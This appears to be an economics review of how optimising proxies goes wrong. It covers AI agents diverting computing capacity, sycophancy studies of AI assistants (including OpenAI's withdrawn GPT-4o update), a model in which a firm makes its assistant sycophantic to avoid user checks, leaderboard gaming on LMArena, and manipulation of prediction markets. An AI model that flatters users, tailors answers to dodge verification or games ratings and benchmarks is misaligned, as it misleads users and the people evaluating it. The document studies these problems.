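The two forces can produce more than one equilibrium. The example sets A to 1, ψ to 0.023, ξ to 5 and ρ to 0.01, so the loss destroys 99% of income. The table gives approximate results for two of its equilibria.

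| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Output before any loss, compared with no diversion | 99% | 66% |
| Probability of the loss | 14% | 99% |
| Share of income people can expect to keep | 86% | 2% |

The technology and the agents' preferences are the same in both columns, but the agents' expectations about diversion differ, and each expectation leads them to behave in a way that confirms it. When agents expect little diversion, profits are fairly safe and useful work pays. When they expect a lot, useful computing is so scarce that another unit would be about five times as valuable as with no diversion, but agents expect to lose 98% of that value.

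A third equilibrium lies between these two, with 35% of capacity diverted. If agents expect slightly more or less diversion than this and keep updating their expectations, they move away from it towards one of the other two. Pinter doesn't model how a real economy would get from one equilibrium to another.

Several equilibria are impossible if

ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) / (4(1 − γ)) < 1,

where γ is the percentage by which output rises when useful computing rises by 1%. The left side is about 1.7 in the example. Lowering ξ from 5 to below about 2.9 would guarantee a single equilibrium.

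These parameters illustrate a possibility and are not estimates. To get a rough idea of magnitudes, Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values and collected twelve sets of answers. The central values all gave a single equilibrium, with between 1% and 7% of capacity diverted and a loss probability of at most 1.3%. Shared risk added no more than 0.13 percentage points to diversion. But most of the answers specified directly how much agents would divert without shared risk, so low diversion was largely assumed. The ranges in one response included a combination of values that allowed three equilibria.

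When all firms install more AI capacity, they compete for the same workers and wages rise, which weakens the restraint that prices place on diversion. Each firm ignores this effect and its own contribution to the shared risk. In the one-industry version, a small coordinated cut in capacity therefore makes people better off if diversion is positive and the risk feedback isn't too strong.

With two industries, adding AI capacity to one of them can raise welfare. Suppose one makes devices and the other makes software, and people use them together. More AI capacity in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so the software firms' agents do more useful work. In one numerical example, this slightly outweighs the extra diversion in the device industry, so welfare rises. A tax on AI capacity could therefore help in one industry and do harm in another.

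### Costs that buyers overlook

Buyers can't pressure sellers over a cost they never consider. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although ink cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. In a British survey from 2000, half of respondents had no information about their own bank's fees for common services. These figures are old, and they don't measure how much sellers gained from buyers' lack of knowledge.

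An honest rival can fail to win customers by explaining the hidden cost. Gabaix and Laibson use two hotel chains to show why. A room costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests who don't think ahead also spend $20 on extras such as parking and telephone calls, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised room price down to $80, so Hilton's total revenue of $100 just covers its costs. The advertised price is a proxy for the cost of a stay. Competition has lowered the proxy by $20 without making the stay any cheaper for these guests.

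A rival called Transparent now charges $100 for a room with free extras and tells everyone about Hilton's charges. Guests who learn about the extras can avoid them, for instance by taking a taxi instead of parking, which is an inconvenience worth $10. Staying at Hilton then costs them $80 plus $10, which is still less than $100, so they stay with Hilton. Transparent has paid for a campaign that brings it no customers, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing". Hilton has no reason to educate its guests either, because it would lose the $20 each of them spends on extras.

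Avoiding the extras is also wasteful. The informed guest goes to $10 worth of trouble to avoid parking that costs the hotel nothing to provide. The trouble is worthwhile for that guest because other guests subsidize the cheap room.

How long such pricing lasts depends on how many guests overlook the extras. If half of them do, Hilton earns an average of $10 per guest from extras and has to charge $90 for the room. An informed guest then pays $90 and bears inconvenience worth $10 to avoid the extras, for a total of $100, the same as at Transparent. If fewer than half overlook the extras, Transparent can win over the informed guests. If the inconvenience is worth only $2, the threshold falls from half of guests to a tenth.

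## What do ratings and choices of AI assistants reward in practice?

Competition between AI assistants may do little to help users who choose the one that agrees with them most. Several experiments since 2025 have tested how people rate and choose assistants that flatter them, and OpenAI has described the effects of training ChatGPT partly on users' ratings.

### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

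OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. One ChatGPT update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Similarly, a bonus for test scores can draw a teacher's effort away from untested work.

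Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. The results were good, as were those of most automated tests, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the users in the trial seemed to like it. But the trial was a weak check on the new reward signal, because both relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

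In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it added that it would test for sycophancy before each release and would block a release over bad behaviour even if users in a trial liked the model.

OpenAI published no figures and called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent information, so it isn't clear how much of the sycophancy came from the new signal. User feedback may also have helped expose the problem. OpenAI reviewed the feedback over the weekend after the release and had concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended.

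### Ratings and hypothetical payments

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models side with the user. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that the poster was at fault in each case. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

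The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, people read about a conflict and imagined it was their own. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave each person either a sycophantic assistant or one that did not take the user's side. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic assistant's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic assistant in the live conversations endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so the result isn't limited to extreme flattery.

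Developers train models on ratings like these, and *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of such training. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries had rated answers from 21 language models. The study used these ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also adapted to each person. In 2025, 530 of the raters, from 52 countries, returned to compare both versions with the original model and with a model that was given a written description of the user.

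Each person talked to all four assistants side by side about four kinds of topic, without knowing which assistant was which. They rated each conversation and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription, from $0 to $10.

| Difference from the original model | Rating out of 100 | Weekly willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings and adapted to each person | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
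| Trained on everyone's pooled ratings | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Given a written description of the user | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training the model on human ratings produced most of the benefit. Adapting it to each person raised what people would pay by only about 10 cents a week, and the evidence for that increase was marginal.

An AI judge then scored the answers on several 10-point scales. Training on ratings raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, specificity by 0.46, and relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend instead of a tool, by 0.63. Among conversations with answers of similar length, people's ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 points higher for sycophancy and 1.1 points higher for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the changes in each trait suggests that the extra specificity added about 2.2 rating points, the extra sycophancy 1.1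 and the extra relationship-seeking 0.7. These are correlations, so the true effects could differ, but they suggest that the ratings rewarded useful detail more than flattery.

People also tended to prefer longer answers. Each additional 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 57% higher odds that people would prefer it, and the models trained on ratings wrote longer answers.

Asking people to bid on assistants instead of rating them made little difference to which assistant ranked highest. A person's highest bid and highest rating went to the same assistant 72% of the time, so a developer that maximised bids would probably build much the same assistant as one that maximised ratings. People's behaviour was less consistent with what they said, as the assistant they spoke to first or wrote to most was often not the one they rated highest.

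Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the four assistants correctly overall, but it picked the participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The simulated audience in *Moloch's Bargain* may have had a similar weakness.

### Choosing between assistants

People may rate a flattering assistant highly when it is the only one they have tried, but prefer another when they can compare. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested this with 500 Americans. Each person described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled assistants in random order. One supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user. All three used GPT-4o and had the same instructions on tone.

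When the researchers asked people which assistant they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. These people were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

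In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a slight preference in the opposite direction. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each 10 of 30 decision tasks. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide savings between a safe account and a fund, or how much tax someone owed. Most tasks involved real money.

Participants first said which way they were leaning on a decision. They then decided without AI, after talking to an ordinary assistant, or after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Even the ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

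On five-point scales, people rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later conversation, though this difference was only marginally significant. Across both versions, they wanted to keep the same chatbot about 65% of the time. The researchers told participants that they would carry out one of these choices for 1% of participants, which gave people a small incentive to answer honestly.

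The choice of model mattered more than flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann ran half the conversations on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2, and people were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to keep GPT-5.2. In this setting, a developer would have gained more users by improving the model than by making it more flattering.

### What the advice did to people's decisions

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, advice from an AI assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted that the advice would push people further in the direction they were already leaning, as a sycophantic assistant might.

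Without AI, the average choices of people leaning one way and people leaning the other were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary assistant narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version left the gap about as wide as it was without AI.

The likely reason is that even biased advice contains information. More than a third of the considerations the ordinary assistant raised went against the user's leaning, and opinions converged more in conversations where that share was higher. People may also expect some flattery and discount it, which would fit the finding that opinions converged more among people who used AI at least weekly.

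Convergence isn't always an improvement, because a question such as how much to give a stranger may have no correct answer. The better answers on factual tasks are stronger evidence that the advice helped.

More worryingly, Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic assistant rated themselves about 1.0 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who used the other assistant. They were also 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. When people only imagined that the conflict was theirs, the differences were about 2.0 and 1.5 points. The other person and their point of view came up less often in the sycophantic answers.

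But this experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the sycophantic assistant left people worse off than no advice would have. Suppose someone's willingness to apologise starts at 5. If an assistant that doesn't take their side raises it to 5.5 and a flattering one leaves it at 5, the experiment will record a difference of 0.5 even though the flattery changed nothing.

A further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, suggests that the comparison matters. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic assistant didn't blame the other person more than those who had talked to a neutral assistant, and they were no less able to see the other side. The experiment didn't measure willingness to apologise, so it doesn't directly contradict Cheng and colleagues.

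Some effects may appear only over time. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, often something they had done or were considering that might be unwise. At the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with others. They also preferred friends and family over the AI for personal advice by a smaller margin than the neutral group did.

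The same people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant as the weeks passed, and they rated their conversations as more helpful than people with the neutral assistant rated theirs. A developer that looked only at those ratings would have seen a successful product and missed the small fall in users' satisfaction with other people.

### Why the studies disagree about demand

The four studies asked different questions about what people want:

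| Study | What the sycophantic version competed with | Topic | Measure of demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An assistant that did not take the user's side | Conflicts with other people | Ratings, trust and intention to return | People preferred more sycophancy |
| Kirk and colleagues | The same model before training on ratings | Open conversation, values, controversy and wellbeing | Ratings, rankings and hypothetical bids | Sycophancy went with higher ratings |
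| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral and challenging assistants | Personal situations | Which assistant to continue with | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary assistant that was already sycophantic | Mostly economic decisions | Ratings and whether to keep the same chatbot | People slightly preferred less sycophancy |

Different baselines probably explain much of the disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues had to remove validating language from their neutral assistant because ordinary models produce it by default. Conlon and Schwardmann started with an assistant that behaved like ordinary products and made it more flattering. People may like flattery up to about the level that products already provide and gain nothing from more.

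Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and on average the models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary assistant in the experiment. Sycophancy showed no upward trend since 2024. This would be expected if companies had already settled near the amount users like, but similar training methods or public criticism of sycophancy could also explain it.

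A second possible explanation is that flattery can replace useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic version gave fewer facts and was less likely to mention the right answer in tasks that had one. People may have disliked losing that information rather than the flattery. In PRISM-X, among equally specific answers, the more sycophantic ones tended to get higher ratings. So people could enjoy flattery but still reject an assistant that offers it in place of help.

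Topic may matter for the same reason, since bad advice about a tax bill is easier to notice than bad advice about a quarrel, where no one can look up the answer. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people were more interested in talking to AI about tasks with a correct answer and less interested when the task raised moral questions. A test based on tasks with correct answers may therefore underestimate how much flattery attracts people who want comfort or support.

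None of these studies let people choose between assistants after weeks of use. In the three-week experiment, each person used only one assistant, and the other studies measured demand after a single reply or a short conversation. Participants also didn't have to spend their own money. The results are good evidence about first impressions, but not about which assistant people would still be paying for a year later.

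### How users' checking could cause sycophancy

The explanations for sycophancy so far depend on somebody liking or rewarding agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that it can also arise without any reward for agreement, because of how users check answers.

In their model, a company advertises how reliable its assistant is at one thing, such as mathematics. A user then asks about something else, such as her taxes, where the assistant may be less reliable. She can't observe its reliability directly, and the company wants her to believe it is as good as advertised. Before she asks, the company chooses how a less reliable assistant will turn its evidence into answers. The user knows this policy but not whether her answer comes from that assistant or from one as reliable as advertised.

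An honest assistant starts from what the user believes and adjusts for its own evidence. The weight β on that evidence lies between 0 and 1, and is higher for a more reliable assistant:

honest answer = user's belief + β × (evidence − user's belief).

Suppose the user expects a tax bill of $10,000 and the evidence points to $14,000. An assistant as reliable as advertised, with β = 0.97, would say $13,880. A less reliable one, with β = 0.3, would honestly say $11,200. Cautious answers therefore make an assistant look unreliable, so the company gains by having it exaggerate. If nobody checks the answers, the best policy is to move them further from the user's belief by a factor of

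√(0.97/0.3) ≈ 1.8,

which turns $11,200 into about $12,160.

Checking reduces the exaggeration because it reveals the truth, and exaggerated answers tend to be further from it. If users check a quarter of all answers at random, the best factor falls to 1.19 and the answer to about $11,430. Even if they check every answer, some exaggeration remains, with a best factor of 1.06 and an answer of about $11,270.

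The result can reverse if users accept answers they expected and check the ones that surprise them. Checks hurt a less reliable assistant even when it is honest, because its answers are further from the truth. It can avoid some checks by staying close to what the user already believes. Cheng and Reshidi prove that if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the best policy makes some answers sycophantic, which here means closer to the user's belief than the honest answer is. In the tax example, that would be a figure between $10,000 and $11,200.

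In one numerical case with the same two values of β, users check almost no unsurprising answers and about a quarter of very surprising ones. The company's best policy then makes about 85% of answers sycophantic. The policy still exaggerates the most surprising answers, because the chance of a check has levelled off by that point and caution gains the company little.

The model also predicts that sycophancy will vary between topics. It disappears when the assistant is almost as reliable as advertised, because checking an answer then reveals little. It also disappears when the assistant knows almost nothing about a topic, because honest answers would all be close to the user's belief and so reveal its ignorance. The company has the assistant exaggerate instead. Advertising near-perfect reliability makes sycophancy spread to more topics, because users then judge each error more harshly. For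 example, a company that advertises its assistant's skill at mathematics could make it more sycophantic about taxes.

Cheng and Reshidi offer no data on whether users check this way or whether companies respond to it. The company in their model also cares only about looking reliable, while real developers have other goals. Still, the model shows that removing rewards for agreement might not be enough to remove sycophancy. Cheng and Reshidi add that more checking doesn't solve the problem, since checking all answers equally replaces flattery with exaggeration. But in the tax example, the exaggeration is only 6% when users check everything. Users might therefore gain a lot from checking agreeable answers as often as surprising ones, if they have the time.

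### Competing for votes on LMArena

Developers also compete openly for people's votes on Arena, a public ranking of AI models that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which RLHF also commonly uses to learn from raters' comparisons. A high score brings publicity, so the ranking is a target for developers as well as a measure of their models.

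In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies tested many private versions of a model on the site and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

Even if all the versions are equally good, the one with the highest score has probably had some luck with its voters. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

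In its reply, Arena pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues' paper gives two conflicting results for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. On the usual Elo scale, a model with an 11-point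 lead wins about 52% of its contests, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%.

New votes can remove the effect of luck, but they can't correct for a company choosing a version because it appeals to Arena's voters. Arena sees this selection as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. That is right only if a vote after a short exchange is a good guide to what people want from an assistant, and the experiments on sycophancy give some reason to doubt that it is.

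Meta's Llama 4 entry in the ranking was a version customised "to optimize for human preference", according to a statement by the site's operators quoted in Willison (2025). The operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they then added the publicly available version to the ranking as well.

Companies can also learn from the requests that visitors type into Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

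Arena replied that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how people would vote. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking. But training on Arena data could weaken this correlation, so the size of the gain on Arena remains unknown. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and Arena depends on people trusting its scores.

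Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Arena instead kept private testing and promised that, when a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

Under the policy Arena updated in April 2026, a company that gets an early score must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can be retested. This rule addresses the problem with Llama 4, but it doesn't stop a company from testing several versions and releasing the one voters like best.

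By October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also included measures of how well AI agents carry out tasks, such as how often their commands fail when they operate a computer. An agent can't improve that score by flattering the user, but it could by attempting only easy commands.

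## Can betting markets steer decisions toward a stated goal without being gamed?

People who rate an AI assistant lose nothing if their rating is a poor guide to its quality, but traders in a prediction market have money at stake because their contracts pay according to what happens later. A trader with good evidence that an event is more likely than its price implies can expect to make money by buying the contract, and the purchase pushes the price up. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) cites several studies in which such prices forecast events at least as well as expert polls.

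A decision market uses these prices to choose between options. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the idea in 1999. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. One market forecasts whether developer A would finish a project on time if hired, and another does the same for B. The manager hires the developer whose market has the higher price and cancels all bets on the other, since nobody will find out whether that developer would have finished on time.

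Hanson's futarchy would use betting markets to choose government policies. Voters, through their representatives, define a measure of national welfare, and traders bet on how high it will be with and without a proposed policy. The government adopts the policy if the prices imply that it would raise the measure. This can go wrong if the measure leaves out something voters care about, if traders distort prices to change the decision, or if they change the measured outcome itself.

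### When the measure leaves something out

*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) discusses futarchy for decentralised autonomous organisations, which operate largely through computer code and usually decide by a vote of their token holders. In Strnad's example, traders bet on whether turnover on an exchange will reach a certain level by 1 January 2026 if the organisation adopts policy X.

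Suppose policy X pays people a small reward for every trade, and many collect it by repeatedly buying and selling the same tokens. Turnover rises, but the organisation has wasted its money. Traders who foresaw this would still bet on the policy because the contract pays on turnover, so better forecasting only makes the organisation more likely to adopt it. The recommender that maximised revenue and engagement at the expense of well-being had the same fault, although in that case a machine optimised the incomplete measure.

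The market also has to estimate the chance of reaching the target both with and without the policy, so traders need to bet on both cases. If turnover has a 70% chance of reaching the target with the policy but an 80% chance without it, the policy does harm, even though the 70% alone may look like an endorsement.

Futarchy addresses omitted values by leaving voters in control of the measure. If it leaves out leisure or the environment, their representatives can add them, and traders will then take them into account. This works when people notice the omission, can measure what was left out, and act before the damage is done. Futarchy doesn't need a perfect measure to improve on existing governments, which overlook things too. Unlike a legislator, though, a rule that follows market prices can't reject a policy because of a harm that no statistic records.

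Strnad notes that a handful of people may choose the measure, even if members approve it in a vote. For organisations whose tokens reflect the value of the whole project, Strnad suggests maximising the tokens' total market value. Market value is harder to inflate than turnover, but it can still leave out effects on people who hold no tokens.

### When a trader gains by misleading the decision-maker

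Cancelling the bets on the rejected option creates an incentive problem, which Othman and Sandholm first analysed in 2010. Suppose developer A would finish on time with probability 0.6 and developer B with probability 0.5, but the market prices them at 0.59 and 0.2. One trader knows the true probabilities and trades last.

Many decision markets in the theory pay traders for how much they improve a forecast. Under a common formula, the quadratic scoring rule, a trader who moves a price from r to the true probability p earns an average of

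2(p − r)²

multiplied by a fixed sum, which is $1,000 in this example. Correcting A's price would earn $0.20 and correcting B's would earn $180, but the trader can collect only one of these amounts. If the trader corrects both prices, the manager hires A and the trader earns 20 cents. If the trader instead pushes A's price down to 0.49 while raising B's to 0.5, the manager hires B and the trader earns $180. The false forecast about A costs nothing, because the manager cancels those bets. The project's chance of finishing on time falls from 60% to 50%.

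The trader has an incentive to manipulate prices even without caring who gets the job. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* traces this incentive to the fact that prices determine which bets the decision-maker cancels.

Lying is riskier if other people can trade afterwards. Someone who knew A's true chances could move the price from 0.49 back to 0.6 and expect to earn about $24. The manager would then hire A, and the first trader would lose about $24 on average. But the first trader stands to gain $180 if nobody corrects the price, so on these numbers lying is still profitable unless the chance of a correction is above about 88%.

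### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues remove this incentive by giving every option some chance of selection and dividing traders' payoffs by that chance. Suppose the manager hires the developer with the higher price 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. Payoffs on the less likely developer are then 20 times as large. An honest trader can expect to earn

0.95 × ($0.20/0.95) + 0.05 × ($180/0.05) = $180.20.

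The probabilities cancel out, so the trader gains nothing by changing which developer is the favourite. Pushing A's price down to 0.49 now lowers the trader's expected earnings by about $24, whichever developer the manager is more likely to hire.

The drawback is that the manager must sometimes make what looks like the worse choice. Here, that lowers the project's chance of finishing on time only slightly, from 60% to 59.5%. But a government choosing between a safe policy and a disastrous one might find even a 1% chance of the disastrous one unacceptable.

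The manager can make the worse choice less likely, but the payments to and from traders must then be larger. With a 5% chance of hiring B, the trader who moved B's price from 0.2 to 0.5 receives $15,600 if the manager hires B and B finishes on time, and owes $8,400 if B is late. At 0.1%, the sums are $780,000 and $420,000. Chen and colleagues prove that if an option's chance can get arbitrarily close to zero, the decision-maker's possible loss has no upper limit. They also prove that no payment rule can give traders the right incentives if some option has no chance of being chosen, because nothing would ever test their forecasts about it.

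*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapts the method to ordinary contracts that traders pay for in advance, so nobody can owe money later. A contract on B that costs 50 cents would pay $20 if the manager hires B and B finishes on time, and nothing otherwise. The average payout is 50 cents, but the buyer loses all of it 97.5% of the time. The theory assumes that traders care only about their average gain, and real traders may be unwilling to bet at such odds.

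The guarantee of honesty also covers only one forecast at a time. Someone who can trade repeatedly may profit by misleading other traders and later exploiting their mistakes.

A decision-maker who doesn't want to choose at random can ask a single expert for a recommendation. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that the right payments can lead the expert to name the option the decision-maker would prefer. In the simplest case, the manager promises the expert $100 if the project finishes on time. Recommending A is then worth $60 on average and B $50, so the expert recommends A and the manager can always follow the advice. But the manager learns only what one person knows, whereas a market can combine information from many people.

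### Pushing a price for outside reasons

These payment rules assume that traders and experts have no other stake in the decision. A company that would profit from a policy might bet on it to get the government to adopt it. Many economists have expected such attempts to fail, because other traders can make money by correcting the price. In one model by Hanson and Oprea, manipulation can even make prices more accurate, because it increases the rewards for informed trading.

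Rasooly and Rozzi tested how quickly traders correct a distorted price. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet on subjects such as elections, wars and progress in AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly chose whether to raise each price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 or leave it alone.

The average gap between the markets Rasooly and Rozzi had pushed up and those they had pushed down began at about 10 points and was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The gap may have lasted partly because traders treat the price as evidence. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, a price that traders trusted completely never returned to its original level.

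More traders and outside information seemed to help markets undo the distortion. In markets with an above-average number of traders, 33% of it disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in the others. The figure was 47% where the forecasting site Metaculus had published a forecast on the same question, and 23% elsewhere. Both differences were only marginally significant, and Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random.

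Most of the markets were small, with an average of 27 traders, and the experiment excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. Winnings were in a currency that users could convert only into charity donations. A follow-up with 110 real-money markets gave broadly similar results over about a week, at an average cost of $16 per market. Moving the price in a large market on national policy would cost far more, and other traders might correct it sooner. A distortion of 5 points would change a decision only when the options were already close. But a small organisation that made decisions this way would be easy to manipulate, particularly if it cancelled bets on rejected options. Someone who pushed down the price of a rival proposal would then get their money back if the organisation rejected it.

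### When traders change the outcome

A trader can also bet on an outcome and then help bring it about. For example, software developers who bet on a release date can work faster or slower. Chakraborty and Das (2014) model this with two people, Alice and Bob, in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*. Each has private information about whether something is good, and each will later vote 0 or 1 on it in public. A contract pays the average of the two votes. The price starts at 0.5, Alice trades first, and Bob may or may not trade before they vote. If Bob doesn't trade, he votes honestly.

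Once Alice has pushed the price above 0.5, she does best by voting 1, whatever she believes. Bob's best response depends on how much profit she has left for him. Under the quadratic rule, if the price is below 0.75, he gains most by pushing it to 1 and also voting 1. If it is above 0.75, he gains more by moving it back to 0.5 and voting 0, so that the contract pays 0.5 and Alice loses money. When Alice expects Bob to trade and vote 1, she sets the price at 0.75, which gives her three-quarters of their combined profit and Bob a quarter. The price and the votes are then very weak evidence of what either of them knows.

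If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice has to forecast his honest vote, and the price becomes informative. But if she thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob privately favours voting 1, this happens only when his chance of trading is below about 5%. The model is deliberately extreme, since each person controls half of the outcome. It applies better to a small committee than to a national election, where each voter has little influence.

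### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

Researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University found signs that traders had manipulated outcomes in a market with millions of dollars at stake (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026, *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*). They studied a contract on the betting site Polymarket that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute period is at or above its starting price. Polymarket originally took the closing price at a single moment, so someone who had bet on a rise could buy Bitcoin just before then to try to push the price to or above its starting level.

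After the contract launched in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50% on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the bet was still close to even, when a small price change is most likely to decide it. In those periods, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds.

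Dai and colleagues classified the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600 in all, as manipulated. Normally, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning just before the close lost 1% of the time. When late trading in a manipulated period went against such a side, that side lost 34% of the time. They identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods over two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

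The profits are weaker evidence than the trading pattern, because the researchers identified manipulators by their gains in these same periods and may have included some people who were just lucky. The upsets could also partly reflect real news, since most of the price movement did not reverse within ten seconds. Hedging is a less likely explanation. A dealer offsetting the risk of having sold these contracts would have little reason to trade when one side had almost certainly won, and would normally build up a position gradually instead of in a final burst.

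Better evidence came in August 2026, when Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price. From 14 August, the average covered the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. Most of the unusual trading stopped, although late news would have kept arriving as before. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts that the researchers identified as manipulators made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. They made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some may have left because Bloomberg had reported the study's findings in July, but the timing fits the loss of the incentive to manipulate the price.

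Averaging helps because a trader will push the outcome only if the gain on the bet exceeds the cost of the push. Suppose someone holds 20,000 contracts that each pay $1, and can spend $2,000 to raise the chance of winning from 50% to 80%. The push raises the expected payout by $6,000, so it is profitable. If averaging limits the same push to 55%, the expected payout rises by only $1,000 and the push loses money. A longer period can also help, because ordinary trading has more time to move the price beyond the reach of a last-minute push. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract also used a single closing price at first, but the late imbalance rose by only about 7%.

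Manipulation also harms people who don't bet. In Dai and colleagues' model, it makes the Bitcoin price less informative, because some of the late trades are made to win a bet rather than to act on a view of what Bitcoin is worth. This is a clear case of Goodhart's law, since tying contracts to the price makes it a worse measure.

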